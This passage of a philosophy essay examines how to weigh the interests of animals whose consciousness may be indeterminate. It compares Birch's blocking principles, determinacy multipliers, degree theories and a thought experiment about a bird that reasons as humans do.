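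A defender can reply that we are sometimes cautious about things we will never find out. A demolition crew should not blow up a building if someone might be trapped in the cellar, even if nobody could ever check the rubble. But there is a fact about whether the explosion would kill someone, and the crew is careful because of what that fact might be. The vet may know everything about the hen's brain, so there is no further fact for her to be careful about. Bainbridge's doctors were wrong about a fact, and she was later able to tell them so. A hen could not correct the vet in this way even if it could talk, any more than Papineau's silicon doppelganger could.

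### Making indeterminacy a kind of ignorance

Epistemicism would restore the analogy, because it holds that there is a fact. On this view, vague words have exact boundaries that we cannot know. In a long series of colour patches that gradually become less blue, patch 545 might be the last blue one. Timothy Williamson, the view's best-known defender, argues that we cannot know where the boundary of "blue" lies because it depends on how the whole community uses the word. The boundary would have fallen elsewhere if a few distant speakers had used the word slightly differently. Someone who guesses it correctly could therefore easily have been wrong, so her guess is not knowledge.

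Ned Block takes a comparable position on consciousness. According to Birch, Block assumes that there is a fact about whether consciousness is F or N but argues that we cannot know it. If Block is right, the vet is ignorant of a fact, and ordinary precaution applies to the hen.

Williams thinks Williamson's explanation fails for moral words. He draws on a thought experiment by Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons about two planets whose inhabitants seem to speak the same language. On Earth, people's use of "permissible" follows the consequences of actions, and on Twin Earth it follows Kant's categorical imperative. Both peoples use the word to guide action and to assign praise and blame. A visitor from Earth would think that Twin Earthlings had different opinions about what is permissible, not that they were talking about something else. This suggests that "permissible" keeps its meaning through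 large changes in use, but Williamson's explanation requires its boundary to move with small ones.

A word could in principle resist large shifts but still allow small ones. Williams replies that the thought experiment is just as convincing if the two planets differ only in how their inhabitants judge borderline cases. Others think epistemicism can survive this kind of objection. Hawthorne (2022), in *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism*, argues that several recent arguments against an epistemicist account of moral vagueness fail. Domosławski, in a thesis on how meanings shift with use, defends an epistemicist account of how moral terms get their reference.

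Even if they are right about moral words, Williamson's explanation of ignorance does not fit the hen well. F and N always occur together in humans, so if distant speakers applied "conscious" a little differently to their own states, the difference would not favour either F or N. An epistemicist would need another explanation of what makes the concept refer to one of them and why nobody can find out which.

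Williams sees more promise in Elizabeth Barnes and Ross Cameron's work on the future, which allows real indeterminacy but keeps the ordinary attitude of uncertainty towards it. There may be no fact yet about whether flooding will stop the trains tomorrow, but passengers can still be uncertain about it in the usual way. This account treats indeterminacy as a basic feature of the world, so it does not require the meanings of moral words to shift. But passengers will find out tomorrow whether the trains are running, whereas all the facts about the hen's brain are already settled and the open question is which property our concept of consciousness refers to.

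### A sure 0.8 against either 1 or 0

If one of these theories succeeds and the vet may regard the hen's consciousness as unknown, she has to decide whether she is uncertain about a fact or about what has moral value. Williams shows why this matters with a choice between two options. One is worth 1 if it meets a certain condition and 0 if not, and it is borderline whether it does. The other has an expected value of 0.8. In the vet's case, suppose relief for the hen is worth 1 if the hen is conscious and 0 if not, as a hedonic utilitarian might say, and relief for the pig is worth 0.8.

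| How the vet regards the question about the hen | Value of treating the hen | Value of treating the pig | What she should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| As uncertainty about a fact, with even odds | 0.5 | 0.8 | Treat the pig |
| As uncertainty about moral value | 1 or 0 | 0.8 | She cannot tell |
| As the equal-treatment principle requires | 1 | 0.8 | Treat the hen |

The second row depends on Williams's view that people should consider their uncertainty about the facts when deciding what to do, but not their uncertainty about morality. On this view, the vet should act on the true value of the hen's relief, even though she does not know it. Philosophers who allow her to average over moral views would give her the same answer as in the first row.

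Williams leans towards treating this kind of uncertainty as factual, though he knows of no compelling argument either way. One reason to agree with him is that the vet already knows the moral rule, that conscious interests have priority, and is unsure only how it applies. But she could have a complete description of the hen and still not know what its relief was worth, which looks like ignorance about value. Neither reading leads her to the equal-treatment principle. Expected value would favour the hen only if she were more than 80 per cent confident that it was conscious, and knowing that the concept has two equally good candidates gives her no reason to be that confident.

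Most people are also unsure whether type-B materialism is true, so they face both uncertainty and indeterminacy. Horton and Ross, in *Evaluative Uncertainty and Permissible Preference*, argue that the dominant views of choice under evaluative uncertainty do not work for people who give some credence to theories on which values are indeterminate. They propose that an option is permissible if it maximises expected utility relative to some permissible preferences. If the vet may prefer either the hen's relief or the pig's, their proposal would let her treat either animal, as the permissive principle does.

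### A choice of whom to rescue

Birch's own objection uses a case in which someone is about to torture a pig and a hen for no reason, and a bystander can save only one of them. The pig is determinately conscious, but it is indeterminate whether the hen is. Birch finds it plausible that determinate obligations take priority over indeterminate ones, but the equal-treatment principle forbids the bystander to consider this difference between the animals.

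If the torture would be equally severe for both animals, the choice is a tie under the principle, so the bystander may save the hen or toss a coin. Yet saving the pig is the safe choice, as it was when the two animals were equally badly hurt. If the hen's torture would last slightly longer, the principle requires her to save the hen and leave the pig, which certainly feels its torture. Birch's wording rules out only distinctions based on determinacy itself, so she could still favour the pig for another reason, such as a better chance of freeing it, but his case need not include any such reason.

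A defender can reply that determinacy should not matter. The hen's status is indeterminate because of how a human concept gets its reference, not because the hen's experience is faint or half-formed. If our concept had referred determinately to F, the hen would have had a full claim to rescue without being any different. It seems unfair to leave an animal to be tortured because of a gap in our concept.

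This reply shows that we should not confuse indeterminate consciousness with dim consciousness. But if our concept had referred determinately to N, the hen would have had no such claim, and again the hen itself would have been no different. The comparison therefore gives no reason to act as if the concept referred to F. The defender would need a reason to think that F matters morally in itself. If she had one, she could say that the hen's interests determinately deserve priority, and she would not need a blocking principle.

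A gap in a concept can also matter when an obligation depends on that concept. In Williams's example, an agent has promised to bring something blue and must choose between a blue spoon and a borderline blue fork. She should bring the spoon, even though only the vagueness of "blue" makes the fork a doubtful choice. Our duties to animals may not depend on our words as promises do, but on the higher priority principle they do depend on consciousness. So if there is no fact about whether the hen is conscious, the bystander has a clearer duty to the pig. Birch's lexical-priority and extra-weight principles are both meant to allow for this.

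### Birch's later framework

Birch's more recent proposals are about uncertainty and disagreement. In *The Edge of Sentience*, he calls a being a sentience candidate if the evidence implies a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough to help design precautions. All adult vertebrates qualify, as do octopuses, many crustaceans and adult insects. People who create a risk of suffering for a candidate must consider which precautions would be proportionate, and Birch suggests that panels of informed citizens could decide. He proposes assuming that patients with disorders of consciousness are sentient. For other animals, his framework is weaker than the equal-treatment principle, because a panel could reject a precaution as disproportionate.

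None of the book's three framework principles or 26 proposals gives a rule for cases where there is no fact about sentience. Birch (2025), in *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, also starts from "our state of uncertainty". He recommends asking whether a being is a sentience candidate, an investigation priority or neither, instead of whether it is sentient. Birch does not withdraw the 2022 argument about indeterminacy or choose among the four blocking principles in either statement of the framework.

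The question of whether an animal is a sentience candidate may have an answer even when the question of whether it is sentient does not. A government that has not settled the mind-body problem can call hens sentience candidates, partly because dualism might be true and there might be a fact about whether hens are sentient. A convinced type-B materialist who knows that hens have F but not N cannot give this reason, because for her it is not a realistic possibility that hens are determinately sentient.

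The government would face the difficulty again when it decided what was proportionate. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that the practical force of Birch's framework may depend entirely on this standard, which he leaves to panels of 150 to 450 people. They expect such panels to favour established human interests. If experts told a panel there might be no fact about whether hens feel anything, its members could count a hen's pain in full, in part or not at all, and they would have no guidance from Birch's framework principles on which to choose.

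## Giving priority or extra weight to animals that are determinately conscious

Birch's objection to equal treatment relies on the claim that a determinate obligation takes priority over an indeterminate one. His last two blocking principles apply this claim to animals. The claim has some intuitive appeal, but it is easy to confuse with a weaker one that favours the pig over the hen in far fewer cases.

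### A spoon, a fork and a knife

In Williams's example, you have promised a bower bird something blue, and you can bring either a blue spoon or a borderline blue fork. You should bring the spoon. But if your only options were the fork and a red knife, you should bring the fork, because the knife would certainly break the promise.

The permissive rule forbids bringing the knife, but it does not explain why you should prefer the spoon to the fork, because bringing the fork is not determinately wrong. According to Williams, you should prefer the spoon because a moral agent prefers a reliable way of doing right to an arbitrary judgement call.

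Williams calls this preference "indeterminacy aversion" in his 2016 paper. The preference does not make the determinately permissible act any better, and he writes that "determinacy as such doesn't matter to us" in the way that morality does.

In *Indeterminate permissibility and choiceworthy options*, Bales (2017) supports the same choice without appealing to reliability. He says one option "indeterminacy-dominates" another if it is at least as good on every sharpening and better on at least one, and he argues that nobody should choose a dominated option. The spoon dominates the fork because it is just as good on sharpenings where the fork is blue and better on the rest. An option that is right on every sharpening always dominates one that is right on only some. The weaker constraint on series of choices, which rules out value pumps, uses the same test.

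Bales's test also applies when no option is determinately permissible. Suppose the vet is a hedonic utilitarian who can give the whole dose to the hen, for 30 units of relief, or give the pig the part it needs, for 10 units. If she treats the pig, she can give the rest to the hen, for another 5 units, or pour it away. If "conscious" refers to F, the functional property, giving the whole dose to the hen is best. If it refers to N, the neuronal mechanism, treating the pig is best, whether or not the hen gets the rest. The permissive rule therefore lets her treat the pig and pour the rest away. Bales would object that sharing the dose is better if hens are conscious and no worse if they are not. Bales's own example has the same structure but involves money.

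Neither explanation gives the pig priority in every case. Both favour the pig when the animals are in equal pain, because treating it is then the safe option. But when the hen is in more pain, treating the pig is wrong if "conscious" refers to F. The vet then has no reliably right option, and neither treatment dominates the other.

The promise to the bower bird obscures this limit because any blue object would keep it. Suppose you had promised to bring the largest blue thing on the table, and the fork was larger than the spoon. The spoon would no longer be a safe choice, because bringing it would break the promise if the fork was blue. The vet's duty is more like this second promise. She has to relieve the greatest need among her conscious patients, so treating a determinately conscious patient is not enough.

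Favouring the pig when the hen is in more pain therefore requires a further principle. Birch says that determinate obligations take priority and refers readers to Williams. But in the passage Birch cites, Williams discusses a choice between an option certain to be worth 0.8 and one worth either 1 or 0. He does not defend a general priority for determinate obligations there.

### Lexical priority and extra weight

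Birch states two versions of the further principle. Both keep the equal-treatment principle's rule for animals that might suffer, but give determinately conscious animals an advantage. The lexical-priority principle (his Blocking principle 3) always puts their interests first, while the extra-weight principle (his Blocking principle 4) only multiplies their interests by a "determinacy multiplier".

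Suppose a pig has a discomfort of 1, each hen has a pain of 100, and the vet can help either the pig or all the hens. The table shows whom she should help, assuming she can add the hens' pains together.

| Hens in pain | Equal treatment | Multiplier of 10 | Multiplier of 200 | Lexical priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hen | Hen | Pig | Pig |
| 2 | Hens | Hens | Tie | Pig |
| 3 | Hens | Hens | Hens | Pig |
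| 1,000,000 | Hens | Hens | Hens | Pig |

A multiplier of 10 raises the pig's discomfort to 10, which is less than one hen's pain. A multiplier of 200 raises it to 200, which equals the pain of two hens. The hens' pain takes priority whenever its total exceeds the pig's discomfort times the multiplier. Under lexical priority, the pig's discomfort takes priority however many hens are in pain.

Lexical priority is even less plausible once we include people, who are also determinately conscious animals. Almost every protection for hens requires someone's money or time. If every human interest takes priority, a slightly higher price for eggs is enough reason to refuse any improvement in how farmers keep hens. A defender could limit the priority to interests in avoiding suffering, but one person's mild headache would still take priority over the agony of every hen on Earth.

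In such conflicts, the lexical-priority principle gives the same verdicts as the view that hens are not conscious and that only conscious interests count. The two differ only when no determinately conscious animal's interests are at stake, for instance when the vet could give a hen a spare dose without making anyone worse off.

Someone who gives non-conscious interests even a little weight has a stronger objection. Suppose her consciousness multiplier is 50, so a conscious interest counts 50 times as much as a similar non-conscious one. Even if the hen is not conscious, its need counts as 100 and the pig's discomfort as 50, so the hen should get the dose either way. Lexical priority and a determinacy multiplier of 200 both favour the pig, so both recommend something determinately wrong.

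This means the determinacy multiplier must be between 1 and the consciousness multiplier. It is meant to reflect doubt about whether the hen is conscious, so it should not put the hen further behind the pig than the hen would be if it were determinately non-conscious. Hedonic utilitarians have no such upper limit, because they give non-conscious interests no weight.

Birch thinks either principle might work for mild indeterminacy, where only a few species are borderline cases. Even then, lexical priority can treat two species very differently because of a tiny difference between them. If consciousness requires a layered cortex, one species might have just enough layering to be determinately conscious, while its closest relative has slightly too little. An itch in a member of the first species would then outweigh any amount of pain in the second. A modest multiplier would give the two species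 much more similar weight.

It might also be indeterminate whether a species is determinately conscious, because "determinately conscious" can itself have borderline cases. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness. Neither principle settles whether the vet should give such a species priority.

One advantage of the extra-weight principle over the permissive principle is that it can recommend a compromise. Suppose the vet, again a hedonic utilitarian, can give the whole dose to either animal or divide it so that the pig gets 8 units of relief and the hen gets 12.

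| The vet's option | Value if "conscious" means F | Value if "conscious" means N | Value with a multiplier of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the pig | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Treat the hen | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Divide the dose | 20 | 8 | 44 |

Williams's rule forbids dividing the dose because that is not best on either sharpening, but the extra-weight principle with a multiplier of 4 requires it. Dividing it seems reasonable, since the pig gets most of the relief it could have had and the hen also gets a substantial amount.

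### Counting part of the hen's pain

A rival to the extra-weight principle gives the pig's interests their normal weight and discounts the hen's, because it is only partly true that the hen is conscious. Williams's discussion of the bower bird shows how this could work. Suppose the value of a situation, for the bird, is the number of blue things in it. We could also say that the value is the number of things for which it is true that they are blue. In ordinary logic the two rules are equivalent, because a thing is blue if and only if it is true that it is blue.

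A gap theorist, who thinks borderline claims are neither true nor false, must distinguish a rule that counts blue things from a rule that counts things of which it is true that they are blue. If a fork is borderline blue, it is indeterminate how much value it adds under the first rule, but it adds nothing under the second. Treating the rules as equivalent would lead to a contradiction. Since it is not true that the fork is blue, we could infer that the fork is not blue. But since it is also not true that the fork is not blue, we could infer that it is not the case that the fork is not blue.

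Rules about truth have the following results for a hedonic utilitarian choosing between the pig with a discomfort of 1 and hens with a pain of 100 each:

- On the gap theory, the hens' pain counts for nothing, so the pig wins against any number of them. Lexical priority gives the same result, but it still requires the vet to help hens when no pig needs her.
- On the glut theory, which holds that borderline claims are both true and false, each hen's pain counts as 100, as it does under equal treatment.
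- On the theory that truth comes in degrees, the result depends on the degree. If it is true to degree 0.1 that hens are conscious, each hen's pain counts as 10, and one hen outweighs the pig. At degree 0.005, each counts as 0.5, so the pig outweighs one hen, ties with two and loses to three.

Williams claims that anyone who thinks value is indeterminate needs a reason to prefer the other version to a moral rule about truth, not that we must adopt such a rule. There seems to be such a reason in the case of pain. If the hen's injury is especially bad, this is because the hen feels it, and the higher priority principle is likewise about whether interests register in experience. It would be strange to care instead about whether the statement that they do is true. Williams's own theory keeps ordinary logic, so it does not distinguish the two versions.

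Gap and glut theories also have trouble with the choice between the spoon and the fork. A gap theorist could forbid an act only if it is true that the act is wrong, and a glut theorist could permit an act if it is true that the act is permissible. Both would then permit you to bring the fork even when you have the spoon. If they swapped these rules, both would forbid the fork even when the only alternative is the red knife.

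A degree theorist can instead tell you to choose whatever is permissible to the highest degree. This gives the right answer in both cases, and Williams thinks it makes the degree theory the most promising of the three. But under this rule, the amount at stake makes no difference. Suppose it is true to degree 0.4 that hens are conscious. For a hedonic utilitarian, relieving a hen's pain of 100 is then permissible to degree 0.4, and relieving a pig's discomfort of 1 is permissible to degree 0.6. The rule therefore favours helping the pig, however many hens are in pain. If we apply the degree to the value of relief instead, one hen's pain counts as 40 and outweighs the pig's discomfort. A degree theorist who wants the amount of suffering to matter should discount the hen's pain in this way rather than compare degrees of permissibility.

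*Ethical Implications of Indeterminate Cases of Consciousness*, a 2018 conference abstract, explores a version of this proposal. It assigns each mental state a number between 0 and 1 for how far it meets the condition of being conscious, and multiplies this by the disvalue the state would have if it were clearly conscious. For example, if a crab's pain-like state has a degree of 0.25 and would have a disvalue of 80 if clearly conscious, its disvalue is 20. The abstract also argues that if a state cannot partly meet the condition, there is no fact about whether it has disvalue, because an intermediate value would have no basis and counting the state either in full or not at all would be arbitrary.

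The abstract leaves two doubts about its own proposal unresolved. One is whether an indeterminate state can be a precise distance from being fully conscious. This doubt is especially serious for the hen, which may have all of F and none of N. If we gradually added layers to an animal's cortex, it might make sense to call the animal partly conscious, but the hen is not halfway between having F and having N. We could call the claim that the hen is conscious half true because it holds on half of the sharpenings, but this fraction would describe our concept and not the hen's experience.

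The other doubt is whether it makes sense to ask what value an indeterminate state would have if it were fully conscious. Giving the hen N would mean giving it something like a mammal's neocortex, and we have no reason to think its pain would stay the same. But when the choice is between F and N, we can ask how bad the actual hen's state is if "conscious" refers to F, since on that sharpening the hen is already conscious. We can get the extra-weight principle's figure for the hen's pain in the same way.

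### Equivalent numbers

Giving extra weight to a pig's need can lead to exactly the same choices between pigs and hens as discounting a hen's need. Let the pig's need be *p*, the hen's need *h* and the determinacy multiplier *m*. The extra-weight principle favours the hen if *h* is greater than *m* × *p*. A view that gives the hen's interests a weight of 1/*m* favours the hen if *h*/*m* is greater than *p*. The two conditions are equivalent, because multiplying both sides of the second by *m* gives the first, so no choice a vet makes between a pig and a hen could show which view the vet holds.

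The views give different reasons for these verdicts. A vet who discounts the hen's pain thinks relieving it is worth less because the hen only partly qualifies as conscious. A vet who uses the multiplier counts the hen's pain in full but thinks the pig has a stronger claim because it is determinately conscious. The second reason needs a defence, since Williams's preference for reliability gives the determinate option no extra value.

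The choice between the two views matters in practice when something other than an animal is also at stake. Suppose an old oak is worth 50 in its own right, a hen's pain is 100, a pig's pain is 20, and the multiplier is 10. Suppose also that the vet counts the hen's pain in full and applies the multiplier only when comparing pigs with hens. She should then help the hen instead of saving the oak, because 100 is more than 50, and save the oak instead of helping the pig, because 50 is more than 20. But she should help the pig instead of the hen, because 20 times 10 is 200, which is more than 100. Her ranking is therefore circular.

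She can avoid this circle by applying the multiplier everywhere, but then the pig's pain counts as 200 against the oak as well. Every human and pig interest would become ten times as important relative to trees, even where no hen was involved. It is hard to see why indeterminacy about hens should have that effect. She could instead discount the hen's pain to 10 and leave the pig's at 20, so that both count for less than the oak. The discount is therefore the better way to state the view, even for someone drawn to it by the pig's stronger claim.

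### Choosing the number

Birch notes that the extra-weight principle needs a non-arbitrary multiplier, but he does not propose one. If the hen's consciousness were merely uncertain, the vet could set its weight to her probability that it is conscious. A probability of 10 per cent would give the hen a weight of 0.1, equivalent to a multiplier of 10 for determinately conscious animals. But a type-B materialist who knows that the hen has F and lacks N has no further fact to assign a probability to.

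Another possible source is a rule that Bales offers to people who think compromise is sometimes reasonable. In his example, Bertha cares only about herself and will enter the Cabinet in a week, after which there will be no fact about whether the person who comes out is her. She can take $100 now, have $1,000 go to that person, or take $50.01 now and have another $50.01 go to that person. If they are the same person, splitting the payment gives her two cents more than the $100. If they are not, it gives her almost $50 less. The split payment is not dominated, but it looks like a poor choice, so Bales suggests adding up an option's values across the sharpenings. The $1,000 payment scores 1,000, the $100 payment 200 and the split payment 150.03.

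For a hedonic utilitarian, relieving the hen's pain of 100 scores 100 if "conscious" refers to F and 0 if it refers to N, for a total of 100. Relieving the pig's discomfort of 1 scores 1 either way, for a total of 2. The hen's pain therefore counts half as much as it would if the hen were determinately conscious, which is equivalent to giving determinately conscious animals a multiplier of 2. Someone who gives non-conscious interests a sixth of the weight of conscious ones would get a multiplier of about 1.7, because the hen's pain would still have some value if "conscious" referred to N.

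The multiplier depends on how many sharpenings we count, so this method is less principled than it looks. If the candidates are N, a fine-grained workspace and a coarse-grained workspace, and hens have both kinds of workspace, the hen is conscious on two sharpenings out of three and the multiplier falls to 1.5. For an octopus with only the coarse-grained workspace, it would be 3. If neuroscientists instead described N in three slightly different ways, and we kept only one functional candidate, the hen would be conscious on one sharpening out of four and the multiplier would rise to 4. The hen's claim to relief would then be half as strong as it was with the original two sharpenings, although nothing about the hen had changed.

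Bales allows some sharpenings to have more weight than others. A reviewer suggested to him that if the person who leaves the Cabinet is very like the one who entered, the sharpening on which they are the same person should perhaps count for more. But F and N fit our use of "conscious" equally well, so that use gives no reason to favour either. If we weighted the sharpenings by how closely the hen's brain resembles ours, we could be accused of favouring our own kind. Bales also does not insist on adding up values. For people who reject compromise, he offers a rule that permits any undominated option that is best on at least one sharpening. In a hard choice between the pig and the hen, that rule permits either and gives no multiplier.

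The vet could also try to work out the multiplier from her judgements about particular cases. If she is sure that a pig with a pain of 10 should come before a hen with a pain of 11, the multiplier must be more than 1.1. If she is sure that a hen with a pain of 100 should come before a pig with a discomfort of 1, the multiplier must be less than 100. These judgements rule out equal treatment and lexical priority, but they leave a wide range of possible multipliers, and more examples are unlikely to narrow it to a single number.

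If nothing else fixes the number, there is no fact about which multiplier in the range is correct. The extra-weight principle then gives no determinate decision in many of the cases it was meant to settle. The vet faces the same kind of problem as someone choosing between an arts charity and a homelessness charity, where Williams says there is no fact about the exact rate of exchange. On his account, the vet may act on any rate in the range, but each choice limits the rates she can use later.

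Suppose she treats a pig with a pain of 10 instead of a hen with a pain of 50. This commits her to multiplying the pig's pain by at least 5. If she later treats a hen with a pain of 80 instead of another pig with a pain of 10, the multiplier can be at most 8. She must then choose such a pig over a hen with a pain of 40, and a hen with a pain of 90 over such a pig. She can choose either animal only if the hen's pain is between 50 and 80. Birch's principle uses a single multiplier, so these limits also apply to octopuses and robots if they are indeterminately conscious. If she gave each kind of being its own discount, she would have more freedom but would also have to choose more numbers.

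An agent who wanted to avoid arbitrary judgement calls must therefore still make one, but it affects fewer decisions. Two hedonic utilitarians who disagree about whether "conscious" refers to F or N will disagree about every case in which the hen needs the dose more than the pig does. If they use multipliers of 5 and 8, they will disagree only when the hen's need is between five and eight times the pig's. That range may still include important decisions. If banning cages would spare hens six units of suffering for every unit it caused poor families, a minister using a multiplier of 5 should introduce the ban and one using 8 should not.

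## The objection from a bird that reasons as we do

Any multiplier the vet chooses helps the patients whose brains work like hers. The pig gets extra weight because it has N, the neuronal mechanism, and N is a candidate for what "conscious" refers to only because human brains happen to use it. Birch develops this point by imagining a being with a different brain that reasons exactly as the vet does.

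### Humans as the doubtful case

In the objection, a species of bird evolves the ability to introspect and to think about ethics as well as people can. One of these birds notices its own experiences and forms concepts of them from the inside. It then forms a general concept of "this sort of state", which Birch calls the concept of consciousness*. If type-B materialism is true, this concept is indeterminate in the same way as ours. It could refer to F, the functional property that the bird shares with us, or to N*, the mechanism that carries out F in a bird's brain. There would then be no fact about whether human beings are conscious*, because we have F but not N*.

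The bird believes that consciousness* matters morally and accepts the permissive principle. It decides to treat every being without N* as non-conscious*, and does so consistently. As a result, it gives a human's interests no higher priority than those of a being that behaves like a human but is determinately non-conscious*, such as a robot that talks and makes plans as people do but has neither F nor N*. How much weight the human and the robot get depends on the rest of the bird's ethics. A bird that cares only about pleasure and pain will give them none, while one that respects any rational agent may give both considerable weight.

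The bird objection affects the four blocking principles differently. Suppose a human vet and a bird vet each have one dose of painkiller. The human vet's patients are a person with a need of 10 and a hen with a need of 30. The bird vet's patients are a hen with a need of 10 and a person with a need of 30. Suppose also that hens have N*, both vets are hedonic utilitarians, and each uses a determinacy multiplier of 5.

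| Principle | Whom the human vet should treat (person 10, hen 30) | Whom the bird vet should treat (hen 10, person 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | Either | Either |
| Equal-treatment | Hen | Person |
| Lexical-priority | Person | Hen |
| Extra-weight | Person | Hen |

The permissive principle allows the bird to leave the person in pain, provided it has not already decided the opposite. The lexical-priority and extra-weight principles require the bird to do so. The equal-treatment principle forbids this, because the bird must treat the person as conscious* when the person may suffer. But if nobody would suffer either way, the principle allows the bird to rank a dust bath for one hen above a concert for a thousand people.

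The lexical-priority and extra-weight principles also require conflicting actions towards the same patients. If both vets faced a person and a hen in equal pain, the human vet would have to treat the person and the bird would have to treat the hen. They would agree on every fact about the patients, follow the same rule and make no judgement calls. They would differ only because each formed its concept of consciousness from its own brain.

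### The whirlpool and the rock

Birch concludes that we are stuck with two bad options. One is to deny that determinacy matters morally, as the equal-treatment principle does. The other is "taxonomic chauvinism", which favours animals because they belong to our own branch of the animal kingdom. The lexical-priority and extra-weight principles lead to it, and the permissive principle lets an agent choose it. He calls the resulting discomfort "genealogical unease" because it concerns where our concept came from. We would be favouring animals with N only because they happen to share our neuronal mechanisms, and the bird would be entitled to favour animals with N*.

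Dung, in *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience*, summarises the difficulty differently, saying that every option removes an important difference, either between determinate and indeterminate moral status or between indeterminate status and none. But the extra-weight principle keeps both differences. With a multiplier of 5, a hen counts for less than a pig and for more than a determinately non-conscious being. The bird is Birch's only objection to that principle apart from the problem of choosing the multiplier.

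There may also be more room for compromise than the image of the whirlpool and the rock suggests. An agent could let determinacy decide only when the patients' needs are equal, since treating the determinately conscious one is then the safe option. In such cases the human vet would treat the person and the bird vet would treat the hen. Both would still be favoring their own kind, but a person who loses the dose to a hen in equal pain has much less to complain about than a person in agony who loses it to a hen with an itch. When the person's need is greater, however, the bird has no safe option, and the permissive principle still lets it treat the hen.

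### What the discomfort can show

Most people who imagine the bird at work will feel that it wrongs its human patients. That reaction alone doesn't show that the bird's principle is false, because people often dislike principles that put them last. Birch claims only that the prospect "should give us pause". He also warns that it would be wishful thinking to reject a theory of the mind because it leaves us in a bleak position.

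The bird is more useful as a test of bias. We are mammals and may favour our own kind when we put pigs before hens, and the bird lets us check whether we would accept the same reasoning from the other side. Some kinds of favouritism pass this check. A parent who saves her own child from drowning, and leaves a stranger's child to other rescuers, accepts that other parents would do the same. "Favour those who share your neuronal mechanism" is likewise a rule that we and the bird could both follow. But the parent acts on a special tie to her child, not on a belief that the other child matters less. The vet who multiplies the pig's need is making a claim about the pig, and she would have to give up that claim to appeal to a special tie instead. Few people think that being a fellow mammal is a strong enough tie to justify leaving a hen in much worse pain.

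The accidental origin of our concept is not enough to discredit it either. Risberg, in *Ethics and the Question of What to Do*, observes that historical accidents partly explain which concepts people have. Our ancestors needed a word for water because they lived near it, but we can still say why water is worth having a word for. We can't do the same for N. If we tell the bird that N makes information available for memory and planning, it can reply that N* does too. Apart from its being ours, everything we could cite in N's favour seems to be something it does by carrying out F. The unease is therefore reasonable, because a human who favours N can't give the bird a reason for preferring it to N*.

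### Whether the bird disagrees with us

If the bird says "humans are not conscious*" and a person says "hens are not conscious", they may not be disagreeing. Suppose each has decided that its word applies only to beings with its own neuronal mechanism. Then the bird is denying that we have N* and the person is denying that hens have N. Both are right, just as two people on the telephone can both be right when one says "it's raining here" and the other says "it's dry here". But one of their patients still goes without the painkiller, and they seem to disagree about whether that is permissible.

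Horgan and Timmons's moral twin earth story supports this impression. Williams takes it to show that a word used to guide action and assign blame will pick out permissibility even if its users apply it by different standards. The bird's word for what it may do has the same role as ours. If the bird says that it may leave the person in pain and the person's doctor says that it may not, at most one of them is right. They disagree about which property gives a being's interests higher priority.

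A parallel argument can be made about "conscious". If the bird told us that there was nothing it is like to be a human being, most of us would want to reply that it was wrong, not that it had changed the subject. If that reply is correct, the bird's concept and ours refer to the same property, and F is the only candidate they have in common. But "permissible" keeps its meaning because of its role in guiding action, whereas a type-B materialist thinks that "conscious" gets its meaning by tracking the thinker's own states. In *Alien Subjectivity and the Importance of Consciousness*, Geoffrey Lee (2012) rejects the view that calling a being conscious merely expresses an evaluation of it, because consciousness seems to be a solid part of the world. If he is right, the moral twin earth argument does not carry over from "permissible" to "conscious".

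In Lee's own case of rival concepts, lobsters fall just inside our concept of consciousness, while a group of "lobster exclusionists" has a very similar concept that leaves lobsters out. We and the exclusionists agree that boiling lobsters alive is wrong if they feel conscious pain, but only the exclusionists conclude that boiling them is fine. Intuitively, the exclusionists have missed an important similarity between lobsters and us. But on the view that Lee calls deflationary pluralism, they may have missed nothing, because the property they pick out could be just as significant as the one we pick out. Lee thinks reductive materialists should find this view plausible, and he also applies it to aliens made of quite different materials.

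Lee's argument is about how important these properties are for describing the world, and he leaves their moral importance for separate treatment. If pluralism were also true of morality, N and N* would matter equally and neither vet could defend favouring its own kind. That would also undermine the higher priority principle, because the bird's interests would deserve as much priority as ours even if "conscious" referred to N and the bird was not conscious. Lee quotes Derek Parfit, who found a related idea incredible, that it might be a merely verbal question whether an insect or an alien was in great pain.

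The bird's moral concepts could also differ from ours. Matti Eklund imagines a community that acts on judgements about what it "ought*" to do, and blames people who ignore them, although "ought*" applies to different actions from "ought". If the bird were like this, the doctor could truly say that the bird ought to treat the person, and the bird could truly say that it ought* to treat the hen. We would still want to know which concept to follow. But Risberg explains that the question of which concept we ought to use may be too easy to answer, since perhaps we ought to use "ought" and ought* to use "ought*".

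Some philosophers think Eklund's case is impossible, because concepts that guide action in the same way must apply to the same actions. Others think the remaining question is real but no language can express it, and still others think no question remains. Risberg argues that the remaining question is what to do, that it has no true answer, and that we answer it by forming an intention instead of a belief. Such an answer resembles Williams's thinner kind of judgement call, which guides an agent's actions without changing her beliefs. On Risberg's view, though, the question can remain even for someone who knows every moral truth.

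Birch's bird doesn't require us to go that far. It differs from us in its brain and its concept of consciousness, but the story doesn't give it a different concept of moral priority. We and the bird can therefore ask, in shared terms, whether interests deserve priority because they register in N, in N* or in F. Each side would need a reason other than "because it is ours", since that would not persuade the other.

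### Siding with the property that both share

This suggests an argument that none of these philosophers makes. An agent who has to settle what "conscious" refers to should do so in a way she could defend to someone who reasons as well as she does from the same facts. We cannot defend N to the bird, and it cannot defend N* to us. F is the only candidate that both sides share, so both should choose it. The human vet would then treat the hen with the greater need, and the bird vet would treat the person. Unlike the equal-treatment principle, this choice would also cover pleasures.

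The cases that support the higher priority principle can strengthen the argument. Every patient whose interests doctors give more weight because she is conscious has both F and N, so we cannot tell from human cases which of the two matters. In the bird's hospitals, F and N* would occur together, and the bird would judge its patients as we judge ours. If both sets of judgements are sound, the simplest explanation is that F matters, because only F is present in all the patients who get more weight.

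The bird would value its own states whichever property mattered, just as Papineau's doppelganger would say "I am in pain" whichever property pain was. One could raise this as an objection, but it is equally true of us. Dung argues that introspection misleads people when it presents consciousness as non-physical, but that this doesn't discredit the belief that consciousness matters, because that belief is compatible with physicalism. If this defence works for our judgements, it also works for the bird's.

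In *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, Pober and Schwitzgebel defend a related idea about which beings are likely to be conscious. They estimate that, over its lifetime, the universe contains at least a thousand species with different basic chemistries that are capable of complex communication and cooperation. If only 2 per cent of these species were conscious, we would be strikingly lucky to be among them. They think we should assume, until evidence shows otherwise, that our position is not so privileged. They add that any sophisticated species without consciousness should also lack some important function.

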